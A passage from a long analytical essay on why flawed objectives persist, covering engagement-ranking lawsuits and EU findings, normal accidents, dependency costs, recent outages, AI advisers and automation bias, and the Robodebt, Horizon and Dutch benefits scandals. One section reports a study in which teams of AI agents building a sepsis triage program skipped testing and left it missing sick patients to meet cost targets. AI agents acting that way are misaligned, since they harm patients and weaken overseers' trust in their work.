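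In the United States, people who say platforms harmed them have sued over how the companies designed their products. On March 25, 2026, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube liable for the effect of Instagram and YouTube on a young woman's mental health, according to TheWrap's *Jury Orders Meta and YouTube to Pay $6 Million*. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. The jurors decided that both companies had been negligent and that their negligence was a substantial factor in the harm, Huamani and Ortutay report in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in landmark social media addiction trial*. A day earlier, a New Mexico jury had ordered Meta to pay $375 million in a child safety case.

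The Los Angeles case centered on features such as autoplay and infinite scroll, and the jury assigned 70 percent of the responsibility to Meta, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta and YouTube Found Liable in Social Media Addiction Trial*. Meta's revenue was about $200 billion in 2025, so it earned its share of the $6 million in damages in about 11 minutes. Both companies said they would appeal. Damages compensate one person and don't require a company to change its ranking formula. The other lawsuits are a larger threat to the companies, since Bloomberg Government's *Meta, Google Risk Big Tobacco-Like Fallout After Addiction Trial* (2026) describes this case as the first of thousands.

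European regulators have come closer to challenging the objective. In February 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, announced a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design broke the DSA. The maximum fine is 6 percent of the worldwide revenue of TikTok's parent company, ByteDance. According to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), ByteDance had reportedly hoped for revenue of as much as $186 billion in 2025. At that level, the maximum fine would be about $11 billion. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless".

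In July the European Commission reached a similar preliminary finding about Instagram and Facebook. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) states that Meta needs to switch off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) calls the legal basis contestable and describes the decision as partly symbolic.

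A second finding about TikTok, on November 6, concerned its main feed, "For You". The European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach* explains that the more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the algorithm recommends, even if the subject is sadness or body image. In *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, Martin (2026) reports that officials called this EU regulators' first direct challenge to a major platform's engagement-based recommendations, and that one official described the investigation as "addressing a business model".

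TikTok already tries to interrupt such sequences with models that spread out similar videos. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) found that TikTok's risk report omits how much repetition the models allow. TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium based partly on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. But the videos in these sequences break no rules, so the number of removals doesn't show how many sad videos in a row a teenager sees. The hospital ministry makes the same mistake when it judges its formula by waits for first appointments.

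All three European findings are preliminary, and the companies can contest them. So far neither the verdicts nor the findings have made a platform replace engagement as its main objective. *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media* (Dittmer, 2026) argues for binding design rules instead of quick fixes. According to Isola, the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act may require companies to let people turn off features such as autoplay. But if users have to find the control and switch it on, they may use it as little as they use X's chronological feed.

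### Why engagement ranking survives

Technical difficulty explains little of why engagement optimization persists. Facebook removed the reward for angry reactions by changing a number. Piccardi and colleagues re-ranked X feeds from outside the company, adding about three seconds when a user first opened the feed. Their work also slightly supports Shulman's prediction that people would use AI to undo such damage. Finding a good replacement for engagement is harder, since users rarely say what they value and their answers can favor their own political side. But companies could reduce the weight on engagement without a perfect substitute.

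Habit matters more, because most people stay with the default. But the company chooses that default, and if Meta switched it to a calmer feed tomorrow, most people would stay with the calmer feed.

Advertisers and professional video makers depend heavily on platforms, but much less on any particular set of weights. When YouTube switched to watch time, many video makers lost views and complained, then adapted, often by making longer videos. News publishers lost traffic after Facebook's 2018 change. These groups bear some of the burden of a change but cannot block it. Advertisers do need people to keep looking at the screen, and so does the platform, because it sells advertisers that attention.

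That leaves profit as the main explanation, and the companies' own decisions support it. Facebook set the angry reaction's weight to zero, and its tests showed no loss of activity. But according to an internal memo from 2020, Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, did not want to extend another correction if it would substantially reduce the "meaningful social interactions" score. Profit does not explain every decision. In early 2018 Zuckerberg said that showing fewer viral videos had cut time on Facebook by about 50 million hours a day, though the company was also worried that people had been posting and commenting less, which threatened its business in the long run.

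The experiment by Piccardi and colleagues was too small to show that platforms could correct more of the problem without losing engagement. They found no significant loss when they moved hostile posts down, but the people who saw fewer hostile posts reshared 0.46 percent of what they saw, compared with 0.74 percent in the control group, and liked 4.2 percent, compared with 5.0 percent. Those differences could be due to chance, but a real loss a tenth as large would matter to a company of Meta's size.

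Fines are also a weak deterrent on their own. If a calmer feed reduced Meta's revenue by 5 percent, the company would lose about $10 billion a year. The largest fine under the DSA would be about $12 billion, so Meta would gain by keeping its formula for fifteen months even if it were certain to pay that fine once. The Commission can also charge a company that ignores a final decision up to 5 percent of its average daily revenue for each day of delay, which at the maximum rate would cancel the gain in this example.

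Recommender systems are therefore good evidence for the fourth premise, that those with the power to change a flawed arrangement leave it in place. They are much weaker evidence for the third, that people build on the flaw until it is hard to remove. Engagement ranking also fails the strict test for path dependence, because the main obstacle to changing it is a powerful party that benefits from it.

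Interdependence plays an indirect part. Someone who dislikes Instagram's feed can't easily leave while their friends are still there. These network effects let the company keep an unpopular formula without losing many users, and the profit motive gives it a reason to do so. Rivalry adds to the pressure, because a platform that made its feed less absorbing might lose viewing time to one that didn't.

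A rule binding every large platform would remove much of that disadvantage. If the Commission's finding against Meta becomes final and survives in court, it will show how much of the obstacle to change was profit. Facebook has changed its weights quickly when it wanted to, so a delay of many years after a binding order would suggest that other people's dependence on the formula matters more than it now appears to.

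## Interdependence and when a flawed part cannot be removed alone

Facebook could stop rewarding angry reactions by changing one number, because almost nothing else depended on it. Much more depends on the health ministry's formula, and the argument's third premise is that a flaw is harder to remove when other things depend on it. How much harder depends on how the parts are connected, and sometimes nobody knows how they are connected until something breaks.

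### How failures and changes spread

In 1984 the sociologist Charles Perrow published a theory of why some technologies have accidents that even good management can't prevent. The encyclopedia entry *Accidents, Normal* explains the theory's two axes, coupling and interactions. Coupling is *tight* when there is little slack, so steps must follow a fixed order without delay and a failure in one part quickly causes failures in others. It is *loose* when people can wait or find a substitute. Interactions are *linear* when people can follow how one part affects the next, and *complex* when parts affect each other in ways the designers did not foresee.

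| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| Tight coupling | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| Loose coupling | Assembly line | University |

Failures in a nuclear plant can be hard to understand because its parts interact in complex ways, and hard to contain because those parts are tightly coupled. A dam is also tightly coupled but much simpler, so people understand what happened when it fails but can't stop the water. A university is complex but loosely coupled, so it can find another teacher when one is ill. At Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, operators could easily have handled any one of four small failures. Together, the failures led them to misread the plant's condition, and over half of the reactor core melted.

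Unlike Perrow's theory, which is about how failures spread, the third premise is about how changes spread. If the ministry's payments arrive a week late, hospitals can borrow money, so the failure does not spread quickly. But if the ministry redefines "first appointment", every billing system has to change. The formula could therefore be very hard to remove even if it never caused a sudden accident.

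In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) described "nearly decomposable" systems, which people can change more easily. Mie Augier and Herbert Simon later defined these as systems in which interactions within each component are much denser and faster than those between components (quoted in Athenarium's *Stacking dolls, hierarchies, and complex systems*). For example, surgeons and nurses on a ward talk all day but may deal with the billing office once a week, so a hospital can usually reorganize the ward without consulting the billing office.

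*Simon on complexity* (2013) objects that small differences can have large effects in some systems, which makes it hard to separate one part's influence from another's. For example, insurers may consult the ministry's rates only once a year, but if their contracts become void when a category disappears, that one contact matters more than many daily ones.

### Generative entrenchment

In *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, Wimsatt and Schank (2004) study a similar problem in biology. They represent an organism as a network, with an arrow from each part to every part it affects. A part's *generative entrenchment* is roughly the number of other parts that can be reached from it by following the arrows. In the simplest models, the chance that a change to a part is an improvement falls exponentially as that number grows.

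Wimsatt and Schank built on simulations in which the biologist Stuart Kauffman let random mutations rewire populations of 100 networks, each with 20 genes and 20 connections. Losing any connection did equal harm, and after 1,000 generations the networks had randomly lost about 45 percent of their good connections. Wimsatt and Schank made losing a connection more harmful if more genes lay downstream of it. Their networks lost about as many connections, but nearly all of these had few genes downstream.

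Wimsatt (2013), in *Crafting Interchangeability*, extends the idea to technology. He argues that standardized parts are one of the fastest ways to create deep entrenchment, because people combine them into many different products. The hospital formula's appointment categories are standardized parts too.

The comparison with biology probably makes reform look harder than it is. Mutations are random, while a ministry can plan a change to one part and adjust the parts that depend on it at the same time. Even biology has exceptions, such as amphibians, in which changes early in development are relatively common, although they would be expected to be rare because so much depends on the early stages.

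### Measuring dependence in software

Software researchers can count dependencies automatically, because code in one file has to name the functions it uses from another. They enter the results in a *design structure matrix*, a table with a row and a column for every component. The matrix below covers the hospital formula and three things built on it. Each row shows what that component depends on.

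| | Formula | Billing software | Staffing rule | Hospital accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula | itself | | | |
| Billing software | directly | itself | | |
| Staffing rule | directly | | itself | |
| Hospital accounts | indirectly | directly | | itself |

The *propagation cost* is the share of cells with an entry, counting indirect dependencies. Here it is 8 out of 16, or 50 percent, so a change to one part could affect half the system on average. A change to the formula could affect all four parts, but a change to the accounts could affect only the accounts.

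Alan MacCormack, John Rusnak and Carliss Baldwin used this measure in *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* to compare the Linux operating system with Mozilla, a web browser whose code Netscape made public in 1998. In the first public version of Mozilla, a change to one file could affect an average of about 17 percent of the files, compared with about 5 percent in Linux. Developers then reorganized Mozilla, and the figure fell below 3 percent. So people can undo tight coupling, at least when one project controls all the files. The health ministry has no such control over insurers' contracts.

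*The Impact of Component Modularity on Design Evolution* (MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin, 2007) followed a commercial program through six major releases over 15 years. Tightly coupled components were more likely to survive into later versions, as the third premise would predict. Coupling may not be the only reason, since important components may both have more connections and be more worth keeping. The surviving components still changed, and their connections changed more often in ways unrelated to new features, which made these components harder to maintain.

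### What removal costs, and who pays

Suppose each system that depends on the hospital formula has a 95 percent chance of adapting to a new one, independently of the others. With 10 dependent systems, the chance that all succeed is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. With 50 systems, it is about 8 percent. If the ministry switched all 50 on the same day, at least one would very probably fail, even though each conversion was fairly safe.

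The result changes if the systems are not independent. If one company supplied all 50 and they succeeded or failed together, the chance of complete success would be 95 percent, but a failure would affect every hospital at once.

The ministry must also decide whether the change is worth its cost. Suppose the flaw does 10 million dollars' worth of harm to patients every year. At a discount rate of 5 percent, permanent harm of that size is equivalent to 10 ÷ 0.05, or 200 million dollars today. If each dependent system costs 2 million dollars to convert, replacement pays only when there are fewer than 100 of them. If people add 12 a year, the total passes 100 in the ninth year. Researchers in the opening example took ten years to find the harm, and by then replacement would cost more than it saved.

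A flawed part with more than 100 dependents can still be removed, but converting them all would cost more than the harm it does. The limit would rise to 200 if the harm were twice as large or if AI halved the cost of each conversion. When officials call an arrangement irreversible, they usually mean that removing it isn't worth the cost to those who would have to pay.

Replacing the formula when 60 systems depend on it would cost the country 120 million dollars and prevent 200 million dollars' worth of harm, but hospitals and insurers would pay for the new software while patients got the benefit. A minister who counted only the next four years would value the benefit at about 35 million dollars, and would replace the formula only if 17 or fewer systems depended on it. A treasury grant could change a hospital's or insurer's decision without any change to the technology.

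Replacing the formula in stages makes failures much less serious. The ministry could run the old and new formulas side by side and convert a few systems at a time. If one conversion failed, engineers could repair it and try again while the other systems kept working. If each attempt had a 95 percent chance of success, all 50 conversions would almost certainly succeed eventually. They would take about 53 attempts and cost about 105 million dollars instead of 100 million.

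Staging has other costs. Running both formulas for five years might add 15 million dollars, and harm to patients during that time would add about 25 million if it declined steadily. The total of 145 million would still be well below 200 million.

Some arrangements can't coexist with their replacements. Sweden had to move all its traffic from the left side of the road to the right on a single day in 1967. Hospitals could manage with two formulas for a while, though some might move patients to whichever formula paid more.

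### Dependencies that nobody has listed

These calculations assume that the ministry knows what depends on its formula. The Google engineer Hyrum Wright observed that once a program interface has enough users, someone will depend on each of its observable behaviors, whatever its documentation promises. Joel Spolsky, a former Microsoft manager, has described how the game SimCity kept using memory after giving it back to the operating system. This happened to work on the older DOS system but crashed the game under Windows. Microsoft's developers added code to Windows that checked whether SimCity was running and, if so, let it keep using the memory it had given back.

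Other organizations could come to depend on the hospital formula in the same way. A charity might use the published appointment counts to decide where to open clinics, without telling the ministry.

Machine learning adds further hidden dependencies. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google described several in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015). A trained model combines its inputs, so changing one input can alter how much weight the model should give all the others. They call this *entanglement* and summarize it as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Other teams may also start using a model's output without its owners knowing.

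As a result, correcting one part can make another part worse. Suppose hospitals' reported waits are always 30 days too short, and a model that forecasts demand for surgery has learned to add 30 days. When the ministry corrects the reports, the model still adds 30 days, so its forecasts become too high. Anyone who knows about the model can retrain it, but if nobody knows about it, staff may decide that the correction was the mistake and reverse it.

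### The outages of 2024 and 2026

On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to Windows computers running its software. The update called for 21 inputs but the software supplied only 20, so the software tried to read data that wasn't there and crashed the computer. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, according to Microsoft, it had affected about 8.5 million computers, less than 1 percent of all Windows machines. But airlines, banks and hospitals relied on them, and airlines cancelled thousands of flights. Many computers could not start up properly to receive a corrected file, so staff had to repair them one at a time over several days.

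A series of outages in November 2026 hit Microsoft 365, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency (NSA) within about a week. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or caused by a cyberattack, according to *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026). Nobody has found that AI caused any of them, and Microsoft ruled it out as the cause of its own outage. AI may be indirectly connected to the NSA's outage, which the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, attributed to urgent repairs of security flaws that AI had helped to find in the programming language PHP.

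The FAA's outage began on November 13, when a technician installed a new router at a radio communications center in El Dorado, Arkansas, without knowing that the fiber-optic line had a fault. AFP's *How a router installation in rural Arkansas brought US air travel* reports that this set off a flood of messages on a backup copper line. The FAA halted departures nationwide for four hours, and airlines cancelled more than 16,000 flights. Bryan Bedford, who runs the FAA, told Congress he was surprised that a router "so far out in rural America" could have such a broad effect.

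In this case the backup line helped spread the failure. The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that backups and safety devices may do more harm than good in complex systems, partly because they add connections.

Microsoft's outage also resembles the accidents Perrow described. Microsoft (2026) blamed a hidden defect that caused trouble only when three ordinary conditions coincided: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from Microsoft Teams had moved to the same servers, and North American use was at its peak. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the defect dated from July and that the outage affected 74 countries.

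### Whether breakdowns lead to reform

One could argue that tightly coupled systems are unlikely to stay flawed for long, because they fail visibly and people then fix them. Some evidence supports this. After its 2024 failure, CrowdStrike began releasing such updates in stages. The FAA stopped installing the new routers within days and disabled 68 already in place (Moon, 2026, *FAA suspends installation of router that led to a ground stop*). *Accidents, Normal* reports that almost all systems that began as complex and tightly coupled later became simpler or looser. *Beyond Normal Accidents*, a critique of Perrow's theory, calls it "unnecessarily pessimistic" about how well people can manage such systems.

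But a dangerous system can run for decades without a visible disaster. Hundreds of chemical plants could have had an accident like the one in Bhopal, India, which killed at least 4,000 people in 1984, but no other plant has. The US government later counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same potential for disaster. In those cases, other necessary conditions were missing, such as a large population nearby.

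When an accident occurs, investigators often blame the operators, which makes it easier to leave the design alone. At Three Mile Island, they blamed operators for reducing the flow of emergency cooling water, although the operators were following their training.

Breakdowns also draw attention mainly to malfunctions. During the FAA outage, everyone agreed that planes should be flying, and engineers only had to find out why they weren't. The hospital formula, however, does harm while everything works as specified. A *Book Review* of Perrow's work notes that he leaves out the main harms of burning fossil fuels because they are diffuse and "happen by design, not as an accident". The same is true of the formula's harm to seriously ill patients.

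Repairs after a breakdown could help a wrong objective last. If the hospital payment system crashed, engineers would restore it and perhaps add a better backup. The formula would then reward quick first appointments more reliably.

Sometimes a breakdown does lead people to question an objective. After the November outages, Brett Goldstein, a former Pentagon official, argued in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI* (2026) that companies had judged their technology leaders by how much AI they adopted and had neglected stability. He proposed judging them at least as much by whether the company's systems stay up. He was criticizing a proxy, but the FAA's and Microsoft's published explanations concern equipment and software, not how companies reward their managers. Stability is also an easy goal to defend right after an outage.

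A long outage that suspended the bonus could expose the flaw in the hospital formula's objective. Hospitals might move staff back to operations, and doctors might notice that seriously ill patients were doing better. To confirm this, they would need records of how long people had waited for operations, which the formula never required hospitals to keep.

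## Whether legal authority is enough to correct a flaw

Even if hospitals kept records that revealed the flaw in the funding formula, somebody would still have to act on them. Correcting a flaw takes four steps: people have to notice it, understand its cause, agree to change it and carry out the change. Formal authority guarantees none of these. The health minister may have the power to sign a repeal but not know that anything is wrong, fail to persuade a legislature that must also consent, or have nobody trained to write a better formula.

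### A model of who really decides

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) models a superior who has the legal right to decide and a subordinate who proposes projects. The model applies easily to a minister and an AI adviser. With probability E, the minister learns enough to choose the best option alone. With probability e, the adviser knows the options and recommends one. With probability a, the recommended option is also the one the minister would have chosen.

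An uninformed minister accepts the recommendation, because choosing blindly could turn out much worse. The adviser therefore settles (1 − E) × e of all decisions. The outcome is what an informed minister would have wanted in E + (1 − E) × e × a of all decisions. The table uses e = 0.95 and a = 0.7.

| | Minister often informed (E = 0.6) | Minister rarely informed (E = 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| Minister settles the decision | 60% | 5% |
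| Adviser settles the decision | 38% | 90% |
| Neither knows enough, so nothing happens | 2% | 5% |
| Outcome the minister would have wanted | 87% | 68% |

The minister has the same legal powers in both columns. According to Aghion and Tirole, superiors lose real authority when they oversee too many activities or have to decide quickly. A ministry that uses AI to produce many more drafts would create both conditions.

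A better adviser also gives the minister less reason to investigate. An informed minister gets the full value of a decision, while an uninformed one gets ae of it on average, so the gain from investigating is 1 − ae, or about 34 percent of the decision's value in the table. If a rose to 0.95, the gain would fall to about 10 percent, and a busy minister could sensibly check much less. Even with E at 0.05, the minister would then get the outcome they wanted 91 percent of the time. So losing real authority does little harm when the adviser's aims are nearly right, though the remaining mismatches get less scrutiny.

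Aghion and Tirole also consider a superior who can stop a project after it has started, but only by taking a loss. The superior stops it only if letting it continue would cause a larger loss. The same reasoning would lead a minister to keep a flawed formula that many other systems depend on.

The model probably overstates the case for deferring to an AI adviser. It assumes that even a recommendation the minister would dislike is no worse than doing nothing. If some recommendations could do serious harm, an uninformed minister should delay or refuse. Superiors in the model also have a reason not to interfere, because people put less effort into proposals they expect to be overruled. An AI system presumably wouldn't reduce its effort, so a minister could check its work as often as time allowed.

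### Noticing and understanding

People can miss an error even when they have time to look. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews an experiment in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82 percent of the time when the suggestion was right, but 46 percent when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 80 to 20 percent. The researchers made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong, a far higher error rate than a real product would have, so the experiment shows that experts are susceptible but not how often they make such mistakes at work.

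Readers may also miss what the AI leaves out. In a small British study that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers examined the same images with and without AI. For cancers the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. An official who reviews a funding formula has a similar problem if the draft leaves out waiting times for operations.

Other experiments suggest that the effect depends on who is checking and how much effort corrections take. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found that members of the American public followed incorrect AI advice in 9 percent of trials, and that West Point cadets were less susceptible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites an experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. But *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies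 Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no automation bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own jobs. This is somewhat reassuring about professional drafters, such as the lawyers who repair AI-written bills for the US House.

AI can also help people notice problems. In a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found per 1,000 women from 5.0 to 6.4 and cut radiologists' reading work by 44 percent. AI helped less with open-ended judgment. When 50 doctors worked through complicated cases, those with access to GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without scored 74, although GPT-4 alone scored 92. Sánchez suggests this is because a radiologist can check a flagged spot by looking at it, whereas checking a diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation. If it is right, AI would help officials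 find a reference to a nonexistent zone more than it would help them judge whether a formula measures the right thing.

Governments often respond to these risks by requiring a person to oversee the algorithm. Green (2021) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people generally can't provide the oversight the policies expect. The requirement may do harm, because it creates a false sense of security and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. Green would instead require an agency to produce evidence that its proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before it uses the algorithm.

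Some flaws are also hard to see when people review one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone independently evaluated it. A later study of 38,455 hospital stays found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Doctors had seen its alerts patient by patient, so they could not easily judge its overall record.

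### Whether people keep the skill to step in

People who rely on AI may become worse at working without it, which researchers call *deskilling*. The most discussed evidence comes from four Polish colonoscopy centers. Their 19 experienced doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of unassisted procedures before the centers introduced AI and 22.4 percent afterwards. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) gives several reasons to doubt this evidence, including that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection and that related measures did not significantly decline.

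A Norwegian trial found no loss of skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 procedures before, during and after a period of AI use. The experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 millimeters in 28.3 percent of procedures before and 27.2 percent after, a difference that chance could explain. The two studies counted different growths, but the Norwegian estimate is precise enough to make a loss as large as the one in the Polish study unlikely. However, the AI hadn't improved these doctors' results while they used it, so they may never have relied on it much.

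Short-term effects are better established. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomized experiments with 1,222 people. In the better controlled of two arithmetic experiments, participants worked on 11 fraction problems, which some of them did with help from GPT-5, and then everyone tried three more alone. Those who had used AI solved 71 percent of the last three, compared with 77 percent for the others. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65 percent, and those who had asked for hints solved 76 percent, though people chose how to use it. The last three problems came only minutes later, so the results can't show whether the loss lasts.

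Nobody has followed government analysts in this way over several years. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* predicts that agencies which keep moving their experts to the latest crisis will eventually lose the capacity to recover. In its simulations this takes 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards, but those figures come from the paper's assumptions, not data. A health ministry might have a simpler problem if AI has drafted every formula for ten years, because it may never have hired anyone who has written one. Similarly, a company may have nobody who understands code that its developers approved without reading.

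### Organizations made of AI agents

If AI agents take over whole departments, as Kulveit and colleagues expect, a minister may depend on an organization in which nobody looks at the overall result. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on 12 business and software tasks. The teams met business goals better but followed ethical specifications less well.

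Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) investigated why in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a manager agent and eight programmer agents built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis. The program was supposed to catch 95 percent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient, but it couldn't do both. Treatment cost $4,000, discharge cost $500, and 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis. Treating only 27 of them, the fewest that would meet the 95 percent target, and discharging everyone else would have cost about $1,445 per patient. The agents therefore had to choose between patient safety and lower costs.

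When all the agents ran on Anthropic's Mythos Preview model, programs built by teams caught a share of cases 59 percentage points lower than programs built by a single agent. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the gap was about one point. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program on real data, to discover that it was missing sick patients, and to try to fix the problem once they had found it. These differences statistically accounted for 84 percent of the average gap. Srinivasan and colleagues call this *diffusion of responsibility*, meaning that each agent did its assigned part and left the safety of the whole program to others.

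Group chats and mutual review did not reliably help. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the safety of the whole program, let it edit any file, and have the manager write down the safety requirements. Authority helped here because the agent that held it was also responsible for checking the overall result. The evidence is limited because all the models came from Anthropic and, on a second task, a news recommender, diffusion of responsibility explained the gap less clearly. The harm of missing a sepsis case was also clear to the agents from the start, whereas a safety lead for the hospital formula could enforce a waiting-time target perfectly without learning that patients were waiting longer for operations.

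### Getting everyone to agree

Even after people understand a flaw, repairing it requires the consent of every person or body with the power to block the repair. The political scientist George Tsebelis calls these *veto players*. Policies become harder to change as the number of veto players grows and their preferences move further apart.

Suppose 10 percent of hospital funding depends on how long patients wait for a first appointment. The health minister wants to cut this share to 0, the finance minister wants 6 percent, and the upper house of the legislature wants 8. Each will accept any change that brings the share closer to their own preference. The upper house will accept anything between 6 and 10 percent, so the share can fall no lower than 6, even though all three agree that 10 is too high. If the upper house wanted 12 percent, it would block every cut.

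Aghion and Tirole note that dividing authority among superiors can strengthen or weaken their control. Superiors who disagree may investigate more carefully because they can't rely on each other's recommendations. But a subordinate may also be able to play them against each other. Kingsland had the simplest arrangement, since a single council could rescind its data center ordinance.

Veto players can also turn a good rule into a bad one by blocking updates, which is one cause of drift. The US federal minimum wage stayed at $7.25 an hour from July 2009 through 2025, while inflation reduced its purchasing power by about a third. Congress could have raised the wage in any of those years, but opponents only had to block an increase for its real value to fall. Those who profit from an outdated hospital bonus could likewise keep it by refusing to reopen the formula.

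### Three scandals, from warning to correction

Officials have kept harmful automated systems running for years after the first warnings. In the three best-known cases, people wrote both the rules and the software, so these cases are evidence about how governments correct mistakes, not about what happens when AI does the drafting.

| | First warning | Sustained press coverage begins | Main harmful practice ends | Years from warning to end |
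|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt, Australia | 2014 | 2016 | 2019 | 5 |
| Horizon, United Kingdom | 2000 | 2009 | 2015 | 15 |
| Childcare benefits, Netherlands | 2014 | 2018 | 2019 | 5 |

#### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme used a person's average income to estimate what they had earned in each two-week period. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year and then lost their job would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks throughout the year. If they had correctly reported no income while on benefits, the scheme would calculate that they owed money.

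The welfare department asked its lawyers about the plan in 2014, and SBS reports that a former director called their advice "black and white". A pilot began anyway in April 2015. By Christmas 2016 the government was sending more than 20,000 notices a week, according to the lawyers' magazine LSJ. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) describes heavy public criticism by then, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

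A court might have ended the robodebt scheme sooner. In 2019 Madeleine Masterton challenged her debt, and government lawyers advised that the method used to calculate it was probably unlawful. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) reports that the department then dropped the debt, avoiding a ruling. That November, in a second case, brought by Deanna Amato, the government conceded that averaging alone could not prove a debt. BTW Media points out that this case ended in agreed orders, not a judgment on the whole scheme.

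The government soon stopped using averaging as the only basis for debts. In November 2020 it agreed to repay A$751 million and pay A$112 million in interest, according to The Conversation. A royal commission reported in 2023, and the government accepted all 56 of its recommendations, some only in principle. A court approved a second settlement in June 2026. By then Robodebt had cost the government more than A$2.4 billion, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026).

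#### Horizon

The UK Post Office introduced Horizon, accounting software from the company now called Fujitsu, in 1999. The people who ran branches had to make up any shortfall it recorded. Alan Bates, who ran a branch in Wales, reported problems in 2000 and lost his contract in 2003. English courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless someone showed otherwise, and the Post Office and Fujitsu held most of the evidence. By 2015, the Post Office and other authorities had wrongly prosecuted more than 900 people.

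*Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven branch managers in 2009. In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that its expert witness had failed to disclose known bugs, but the Post Office did not tell the people already convicted. Bates and 554 others sued, and in December 2019 a judge found that bugs could have caused the shortfalls. The Court of Appeal overturned 39 convictions in 2021. After a television drama in January 2024 caused public outrage, Parliament overturned hundreds more within five months. Branches were still using Horizon in 2025 because the Post Office had not managed to replace it.

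#### Dutch childcare benefits

The Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. Officials read the law as requiring parents to repay a whole year's benefit for a small mistake, so a parent missing proof of a €200 payment could owe €10,000. From 2013 the authority also used a risk-scoring program that rated applicants as riskier if they didn't have Dutch nationality.

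Eva González Pérez, a lawyer for families in Eindhoven, began challenging the authority in 2014. In March 2017 one of its own legal advisers, Sandra Palmen, wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the families. The national ombudsman reached a similar conclusion that August. Journalists and two members of parliament then kept pressing the issue.

The country's highest administrative court had upheld the strict reading for years, but in October 2019 it decided that the same law allowed smaller repayments. Nobody had to amend the statute to correct the worst of the problem. The government resigned in January 2021 after a parliamentary inquiry condemned its conduct.

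### What the correctors relied on

In each case, someone understood the flaw years before those in charge acted. Better information alone would probably not have been enough, because officials had reasons to ignore it, such as budget savings in Australia and past convictions in Britain. Outsiders eventually overcame this resistance.

They could do so partly because the victims knew they had been harmed. A person with a Robodebt notice could compare it with old payslips, and journalists had people to interview. Lawyers had clients, a defendant and a claim that the government had broken the law. Inquiries could then demand internal documents. But the average Robodebt recovery was only about A$1,900, too little for most people to justify hiring a lawyer. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded service, represented both Masterton and Amato, and a class action combined the smaller claims.

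A wrong objective whose harm is spread across many people might supply none of this. Suppose 10,000 seriously ill patients a year each face a 5 percent risk of dying, and the hospital formula raises that risk to 5.5 percent. Expected deaths nationally would rise from 500 to 550 a year. A hospital with 100 such patients would expect 5.5 deaths instead of 5, but chance alone often changes that number by two. Chance typically changes the national total by about 22, so a careful analyst might notice the increase there, but no family could tell whether the formula had killed their relative.

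Researchers have found one such flaw without a victim's complaint. Sánchez describes an audit of a commercial program that selected American patients for extra care. The program used past spending as a proxy for illness, but hospitals spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so the program overlooked many Black patients. Using records of 49,618 patients from one hospital, the researchers estimated that measuring illness directly would raise the Black share of those selected from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

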